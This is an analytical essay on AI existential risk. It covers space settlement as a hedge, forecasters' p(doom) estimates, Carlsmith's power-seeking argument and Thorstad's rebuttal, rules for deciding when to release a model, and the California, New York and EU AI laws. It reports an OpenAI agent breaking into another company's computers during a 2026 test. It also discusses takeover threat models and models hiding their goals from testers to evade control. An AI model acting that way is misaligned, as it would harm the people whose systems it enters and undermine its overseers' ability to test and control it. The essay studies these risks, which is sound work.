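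One way to narrow the gap is to accept less independence. Another reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils* pointed out that a settlement with a few years of supplies could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then send people back. That would protect against those disasters, but after an AI takeover there might be no safe Earth to return to.

AI itself could speed up the settlement of Mars. Robots could build farms and factories there before anyone arrived, and a superintelligence might do in a few years what would take people a century. But humanity would first have to survive the creation of that superintelligence, so the settlement could protect people only from later dangers.

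### Garrett and the silence of the sky

The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that this order of events is common across the universe. In *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), he tries to explain why searches for signals from other civilisations have found none. He proposes that artificial superintelligence is the "Great Filter", a step that almost no civilisation gets past. He argues that computing improves quickly, while settling other planets requires a great deal of energy, new materials and years of work in harsh places. Civilisations would therefore develop superintelligence while they still lived on one planet, and would typically last less than 200 years after becoming technologically advanced.

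Short lifespans would explain why we have not detected other civilisations, even if they arise often. If a new one appeared somewhere in the galaxy every ten years and each lasted 200 years, about 20 would exist at any time, scattered among more than 100 billion stars, and astronomers could easily miss them. Garrett concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI, and that humanity should also work towards living on several planets.

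The silence is weak evidence for Garrett's explanation. Intelligent life may be very rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that so little is known about how life begins that people should not be surprised to be alone. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers might also spread through space, and astronomers might then see what it built. Garrett's filter fits the silence best if such systems stay where they were built or soon stop working, but a distant colony would also have the best chance of surviving those systems.

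His point about timing does not depend on whether aliens exist. If people can build superintelligence decades before they can live independently on Mars, they have to make it safe while everyone is still on one planet. That supports his advice to regulate AI, but it gives much less support to his advice to settle space, since by his own account settlement takes too long.

### Could settlement end the time of perils?

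Thorstad doubts that settlement could end the time of perils soon enough, and the formula gives some support to this view. In his model, the future is worth about 19 ordinary centuries if the risk stays at about 5% a century for ever. A second settlement raises this to 47 centuries if most of the risk is local and 24 if most of it is common. Neither value is close to astronomical, because the common risk recurs every century.

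*Space settlement and the time of perils* answers that enough isolated settlements would also reduce the risks they all share. If some settlements received no messages or visitors, then AI, tyranny and dangerous ideologies would threaten only the others. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a very long future.

This probably needs settlements around other stars, which are far in the future. If they are five centuries away and the risk until then is 20% a century, humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving to build them. Even with those odds, halving this century's risk would be worth about 41 ordinary centuries if the risk then fell to 0.1% a century, compared with half of one if it never fell. So Thorstad's doubts about timing do not defeat the argument on their own, though he could still doubt that the later risk would be so low.

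One reader thought it might rise instead. If any civilisation in the galaxy could build something that destroys all the others, such as a swarm of self-replicating machines, every new colony is another place where that could happen. In a version of the earlier example, suppose each settlement has a 2% chance per century of causing a disaster that kills everyone everywhere, and a 3% chance of dying from a local one. Total risk falls from 4.9% with one settlement to 4.0% with two, then rises to 5.9% with three and keeps rising with each settlement after that.

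The reply to Thorstad does little to show whether anyone should pay for rockets now. If settlers will not reach the stars for centuries, people today can help them at least as much by working on AI safety as by working on settling Mars.

### A duty to settle, or cheaper shelters?

*Space Colonization and Existential Risk* examines whether people are obliged to settle space. The philosopher Ian Stoner had argued that people should not colonise Mars, because settlers would contaminate an object of great scientific interest. He also thought settlement would protect against only a narrow range of risks, since people would take war and environmental destruction with them.

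Gottlieb replies with a thought experiment. Archaeologists find a pyramid containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but they would have to destroy the pyramid to get it. He thinks most people would allow this even if the project was expensive and likely to fail. Saving humanity is more important than curing cancer, he argues, so it should also outweigh the scientific value of an untouched Mars. He answers the objection about war by saying that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars.

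At most, this shows that settling Mars is permissible. Gottlieb also sketches an argument that it is a duty: people ought to ensure humanity's long-term survival, this obliges them to take on the feasible projects that make survival most likely, and settling Mars is one of those projects. He admits that the argument needs much more work. A defender would have to explain why people owe anything to generations that may never exist, show that no other duty outweighs this one, and say how much of it falls on people today. They would also have to compare settling Mars with everything else that reduces existential risk. The pyramid story leaves out that comparison because it stipulates that the vial is the best hope of a cure. In later work, Gottlieb favours settling space, but without much confidence.

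Cost is the obvious problem. Gottlieb reports that launching a kilogram into low orbit cost $54,500 on the space shuttle, that SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of 20, and that SpaceX was aiming for $10 per kilogram with Starship. Putting one tonne into orbit for each of a million settlers would cost about $2.7 trillion at the Falcon 9 price and $10 billion at the Starship target. Neither figure includes the trip to Mars or anything the settlers would need to buy. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost less than $400 billion.

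The Practical Ethics post says that refuges on Earth would be cheap by comparison, but that a refuge on Mars would be isolated by default. Communication delays would limit the spread of dangerous information, and attackers would need interplanetary weapons. Such a refuge might also help against dangers that nobody has thought of. Still, the post says it is unclear whether space is the best use of the money, and that a base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. One reader said that Earth would be paradise compared with Mars even after a nuclear war and a pandemic.

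The author answered that sealed, self-sufficient habitats designed for Mars would make excellent refuges on Earth. That is a good reason to develop them, but builders could put the first ones underground or in Antarctica, where repairs and rescue would be far easier than on Mars.

Defenders of settlement also say that it does not compete with other safety work for money. Gottlieb cites Ord's suggestion that an inspiring project could increase total spending on protecting humanity. This is plausible for Musk, who might not otherwise spend the money on respirators, but less plausible for a government that funds both settlement and respirators from the same budget.

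### New dangers

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, thinks settlement would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that it would probably fail as a hedge, and that the attempt would distract people from problems on Earth and make them more careless about them. As Gottlieb summarises him, expansion through the solar system would also create or worsen six kinds of danger:

- wars between worlds
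- deliberate asteroid strikes, using the technology meant to deflect asteroids
- looser controls on dangerous technologies
- totalitarian government
- populations so different, biologically or culturally, that they stop seeing each other as human
- technologies whose dangers nobody can yet foresee

The first two are closely linked, because a settlement that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Gottlieb replies that defences spread around the solar system could stop more natural asteroids and reach them sooner. But natural strikes large enough to threaten humanity are extremely rare, so a small chance of a deliberate one could easily cancel that benefit.

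*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that distance makes war between worlds difficult and leaves them less to fight about, and compares them to Bolivia and Bhutan, which have hardly any dealings with each other. Deudney expects something more like "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and warns that giant lasers could cross the inner solar system quickly. A reader cited an estimate that lasers are effective only up to about one light second against a target that can react. Mars is about three light minutes from Earth at its closest, so it would be well out of range of lasers, though missiles could still reach it.

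Distance also determines whether anyone could enforce rules on a settlement. Gottlieb discusses an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can hold together if messages take up to three months to arrive and armies up to six. Mars is within those limits, but a message to the nearest star would take more than four years. Earth could therefore inspect a settlement on Mars, but it could also attack it, and an AI could reach it. A settlement around another star might be too far away for any of these, but nobody could stop its inhabitants from building something dangerous.

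On AI, Deudney fears that settlers would escape restraints on superintelligence. Gottlieb finds this example curious, because settlers would know that distance did not protect them from it. He also expects superintelligence, if anyone builds it, to arrive before settlement or alongside it. His point about timing is convincing, but his point about what settlers would know is less so, because companies on Earth already know that they share the risk and are racing to build it anyway.

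Settlement could increase the overall risk even if Deudney is right about only some of the six dangers. In the example with mostly local risk, a second settlement no longer reduces the overall risk if it raises the common risk from 2% to about 4.9%. If most of the risk is common, an increase from 4% to just under 5% is enough to cancel the benefit.

### What this means for AI policy

Earlier space settlement adds very little to the case for speeding up AI. If Earth's local risk is 3% a century, each year without a second settlement exposes humanity to a risk of about 0.03%. So if rushing AI by a year brought settlement forward by a year, an increase of just 0.03 percentage points in the chance that AI kills everyone would cancel the benefit, even if the settlement gave perfect protection against local disasters. Faster AI might still be worthwhile because of the lives it could save.

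Others might want to delay AI until a settlement exists. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a Mars settlement would survive in half of those cases. Waiting a century for the settlement would reduce that risk by five percentage points. Other existential risks totaling about 0.05% a year would cancel the reduction over that century, and at 0.1% a year they would add nearly ten points.

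A century of safety research would also change the calculation. If it reduced the danger by only 1% a year, a 10% risk would fall to 3.7%, a bigger reduction than the settlement provides. The settlement would then lower the risk by less than two further percentage points. The case for so long a delay should therefore rest on safety research, with the settlement as a supplement at most.

Space settlement is close to irrelevant to decisions in the next few years, except those about space law. AI companies and regulators should assume that everyone will be on Earth when superintelligence arrives, and building rockets does not entitle an AI company to looser rules. If AI could make settlement quick, rules about who may claim planets and asteroids need to exist before the robots leave Earth, since the first claims could become permanent.

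## Whether the probabilities are good enough to act on

Almost every calculation so far, including those for the best safety budget, the best launch date and the value of a settlement on Mars, depends on an estimate of the risk from AI. No disaster of this kind has ever happened, so researchers have no past cases on which to base that estimate. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and people in the industry exchange best guesses called p(doom).

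### Where the estimates come from

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. Some respondents estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

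Those answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, because the second includes the first. The wording of questions affected other answers too. Researchers asked when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold, depending on how researchers asked.

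A tournament in 2022 gave people more time to think and better reasons to do so. It brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. They also rewarded good arguments. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

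Newer surveys mostly ask about smaller disasters. The same institute started a standing panel in June 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. The study defined "catastrophic" harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

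| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% or 10% (medians) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (median) |
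| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | "Catastrophic" harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks (means) |

These outcomes are very different. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so the last row is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. The estimates in the two newest rows about mass death depend on how fast AI improves, where "rapid" means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. For someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the relevant estimate is therefore the 10%.

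Expert panels can also disagree about similar events. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, as Saeri and colleagues found, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but it can't fall below the 21.5% the experts gave to the most likely single risk. The gap may be partly because the second study included gradual and intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

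Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a talk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend a talk on AI extinction are probably more worried about it than most. Individual estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero.

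The forecasters have a short track record. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and the specialists had given 8.6%.

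This is a good reason to discount forecasts that rely on AI improving slowly. It is less useful for deciding whom to trust about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the people with the best scores did not lean toward any one view of the long-run risk. Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040 within nine months, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median forecast for the length of the longest task AI would reliably complete by the end of 2026 was about three and a half hours, and a model had already passed three hours before the survey closed in May.

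### The case for ignoring them

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want resilience at the centre of AI policy, think governments should not use these figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that forecasters have only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

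One way to support a probability is to point to past cases. Insurers price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". For AI, people have used the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few to show a trend, and they come from today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

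Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts larger than any that people have seen, because they have watched thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on inventions and political choices, which no accepted model covers.

The remaining evidence for an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both always know the true probability, but one never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell them apart confidently. A good record of forecasting elections therefore can't rule out that someone's 1% estimate for extinction is ten thousand times too high.

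The number is so large because few of the events in the example are rare. If a forecaster gave each of 300 independent disasters a 1% chance and none happened, the forecasts would already look too pessimistic, because a true 1% rate would produce at least one disaster about 95% of the time. But nobody can assemble 300 independent events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence, so this reply doesn't solve the lack of a reference class.

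Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave possible biases in the other direction to a footnote, because they think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict AI. Yet the clearest error on record is an underestimate of AI progress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which could make their estimates too low. Nobody has shown whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

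### The argument from power-seeking

The nearest thing to a theory is the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided it into six steps and in 2021 gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held:

1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that are powerful and independent enough to be dangerous (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
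3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

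Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the support for steps 3 and 4, which comes from "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that systems with many different goals will pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad agrees that power is useful. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

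The usual examples fall well short of that. One system, rewarded for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such failures come from very simple systems with crude goals, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

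Thorstad then turns to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Suppose an agent can end up in one of seven states, including shutdown. Shuffling the rewards among the states at random puts the highest reward on shutdown only one time in seven. In that sense, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. He answers that developers don't pick goals by shuffling. Someone who prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her isn't lucky to have avoided the many worse preferences that a shuffle could produce.

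He also shows that the same reasoning can lead to a silly conclusion. If the shutdown state is replaced with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If this prediction is right, developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. But if it is wrong because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour in general.

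This is a convincing answer to the theorem. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a system hiding its goals would give the same reply, and far more capable systems now act on their own for hours. During a test in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into another company's computers. This was more than a minor mistake, though nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity.

Thorstad also thinks the argument must show that a "wide range" of intelligent agents would probably pursue catastrophic power, but one such agent could be enough. If 20 powerful systems each had an independent 1% chance of having such goals, the chance that at least one did would be 18%, though the others might stop it. Thorstad gives no probability of his own. Someone who found him persuasive and cut the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 10% would get a total of 0.8%, and would still have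 to add the risks from misuse and gradual disempowerment.

### Refusing to estimate

A government that declines to put a number on the risk still has to accept or reject particular policies. Suppose a safety measure would cost the United States $34 billion and cut the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 10,000. An official who agrees the measure would work, but rejects it because the danger is speculative, is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

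Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This seemingly neutral advice rules out every measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is real. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that this is itself a judgement about existential risk and should be treated as equally uncertain. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit near 0.015%.

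*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, another reply, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can check who has been right about AI progress. That is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is a weaker defence of extinction forecasts, because feedback is slow and there are few good short-term stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. The tournament's designers had acknowledged both problems in advance, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022).

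Another reader's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the estimates don't specify how much safety work they assume. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect it, and compare that with the chance if somebody does. AI has no such baseline, because developers have to make a system do what its users want in order to sell it. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 5% might be assuming a great deal of safety work or very little. Policymakers need an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk, and hardly any of the surveys ask for one.

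More evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. On extinction, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but disagree about how fast abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Both disagreements can be tested against what happens, though the evidence on recovery might come too late to act on.

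### Cluelessness and the pause

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not help much if nobody could tell which policies reduce it. Philosophers use the term cluelessness for being unable to tell whether an act makes the far future better or worse. For example, a driver who stops for a pedestrian holds up other people for a few seconds, which may change when some couple conceives a child, and that child might grow up to be a tyrant. Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this possibility shouldn't affect the driver's decision, because driving on might just as easily have produced a tyrant. Decisions are harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them.

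A pause in AI development looks like one of the difficult cases. Suppose a superintelligence from a careful developer would carry a 5% risk of extinction, and one from a careless rival 15%. The careful developer has an 80% chance of getting there first, so the overall risk is 7%. If it pauses for safety work, its own risk falls to 3%, but the rival's chance of winning rises from 20% to some higher figure, $s$. The overall risk is then

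$$(1-s)\times 3\% + s\times 15\% = 3\% + 12\%\times s$$

The pause makes people safer if $s$ is below one third. If $s$ is 25%, the risk falls to 6%, and if $s$ is 60%, it rises to 10.2%. Someone who can't say which value is closer to the truth doesn't know whether the pause would save lives or lead to more deaths.

But this is ordinary ignorance about one quantity. Intelligence agencies can reduce it by estimating how far behind the rival is, and negotiators can change the quantity itself. If both developers paused, $s$ might stay at 20%, and the risk would fall to 5.4% even if the rival learned nothing about safety in the meantime. The worry about careless rivals is therefore a much weaker objection to a joint pause that inspectors can verify than to pausing alone.

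Researchers still disagree about how fast AI should progress when competition between projects is set aside. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster, and 27% preferred the current speed.

Other effects of a pause are much harder to assess. A pause might leave behind an international agency that governs well for centuries, or one that nobody can remove. It might also change which country's values spread into space. No study of leads and rivals will settle these questions. The effects of not pausing are just as obscure, so this uncertainty does not favour racing ahead. It does weaken the argument from the size of the future, which depends on those distant centuries, but it barely affects the argument from people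 now alive, which counts only the next few decades.

Extinction is also an easier case than most, because its effect on humanity is certain to be permanent. People can still doubt whether a policy prevents it, and those who fear that the future may contain more misery than happiness can also doubt whether survival is good.

### Rules that need no exact figure

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Releasing it now could kill all 8 billion people, and the developer's advisers put the chance at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Another year of testing would halve that chance, but 5 million people would die because medical advances would arrive a year later.

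In expectation, waiting saves 4 million lives if the risk is 0.1%, 40 million if it is 1% and 400 million if it is 10%. A developer who wants to save the most lives should therefore release at 0.1% and wait at the two higher risks. The difference between 1% and 10%, which people often debate, doesn't affect this decision.

Uncertainty about the risk strengthens the case for waiting. A developer who is nearly sure the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 1-in-400 chance that it is really 10%, should be roughly indifferent between proceeding and waiting. If that chance is any higher, waiting is better. In effect, the highest estimate the developer takes seriously determines the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this, and it is a good reason to look for rules that depend less on such guesses.

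The best-known is precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That doesn't settle the case, because judging whether a year's delay is cost-effective requires an estimate of the risk. A stricter version requires the developer to show that the model is safe, which it could not do at any of the three risks, so it would have to wait. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids every option, since waiting also does serious damage. In this case, 5 million people die. A defender of strict precaution has to explain why extinction deserves more caution than those deaths, and the obvious answer is that extinction is permanent.

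Someone might instead use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't favour either option here, because releasing now could kill everyone and so could releasing in a year, when half the risk would remain. The developer could break the tie by minimising the probability of the worst outcome, which is similar to following maxipok. That would mean waiting at all three risk levels. It would also mean waiting if the risk were one in a billion, when a year's delay would save four lives in expectation and lose 5 million.

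A threshold avoids that absurdity. If the developer waits whenever the risk is above 0.5%, it releases at 0.1% and waits at 1% and 10%, and it needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Forecasters can disagree even about that. When the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk from all AI this century, their medians were on opposite sides of 0.5%. A threshold for each release also lets the total risk grow as releases add up, as Häggström warned. Regulators could limit the total instead, but then they would need to add up estimates that nobody trusts individually.

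Preferring reversible steps is more practical. The developer could offer the model to a few vetted users on its own servers and watch what happens. It would not publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall copies. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, this gives most of the early benefit and keeps the option of stopping. At 10%, whether this approach is good enough depends on how the disaster would start. If the danger is misuse, the developer may notice and withdraw the model. If the model might be hiding its goals and could copy itself elsewhere, even a small release could be irreversible.

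The last rule is to commit in advance to actions that depend on what the model can do. For example, the developer could promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will hold the model back until specified safeguards work. The decision is then the same whichever adviser is right about the risk, because it depends on the test result. People who disagree completely about p(doom) can still agree on that result.

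Someone still has to choose which abilities should trigger the commitment, and that requires estimating what those abilities would lead to. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small attempt to do this. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated, among other things, the probability that AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Such conditional forecasts are easier to check than a p(doom), because the condition either happens within a few years or does not. The tests for these abilities are less dependable than the forecasts, because a model may conceal an ability and METR has found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

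| Rule | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives in expectation | Release | Wait | Wait |
| Strict precaution | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Compare the worst outcomes | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimise the chance of the worst outcome | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Wait if the risk is above 0.5% | Release | Wait | Wait |
| Prefer reversible steps | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release only if the developer could notice and stop the danger in time |
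| Commitments triggered by capabilities | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |

The last two rules work best together, with limited release as the default and the tests used to decide when to stop. They hold up well against Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism because they lead to the same decision whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%, the distinction forecasters seem least able to make. They are least reliable at 10%, where much depends on whether a capable system would want power badly enough to deceive its testers. Thorstad raises this question and gives reasons for doubt, but no test that a developer could run before release.

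## How the reasoning enters laws and company decisions

Legislators and AI companies have begun to act on warnings of catastrophe without agreeing on how likely one is. None of the main laws mentions a probability of extinction. They cover much smaller disasters, and computing power determines which developers they apply to. Companies rely more on their own judgement of the danger and on what they expect their rivals to do.

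### California: from a warning to a duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a stricter bill that failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their report, they argued for disclosure, partly because tobacco and oil companies had known about the harm from their products long before the public did. They did not estimate the odds of a disaster. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to codify the group's recommendations.

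California's SB 53 describes the danger of advanced AI in modest terms. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings do not mention extinction or future generations. The legislature also found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of the law therefore turns existing promises into legal duties.

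SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
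- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

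California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. Each developer decides in its own framework when to hold a model back, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its framework or lies about it. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's,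 as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes, and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and gave its financial regulator the power to write further rules.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader idea, "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing it. Developers of all these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft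 and report serious incidents.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that sign must assess four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. They also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This promise is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a rule for stopping, though the developer proposes the standard for acceptable risk.

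| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | No fixed number |
| Computing threshold | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{25}$ operations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same, with faster incident reports | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
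| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same cap for New York. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

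The computing thresholds may already be out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and some far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, so some of these models might still count as frontier models. If they don't, a developer could release one of the world's most capable models without the report the law requires for frontier models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

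A December 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Even companies that want regulation may prefer a single federal law. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

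### Why fifty deaths?

Legislators who take extinction seriously still have good reasons to set the threshold at 50 deaths, even though extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people.

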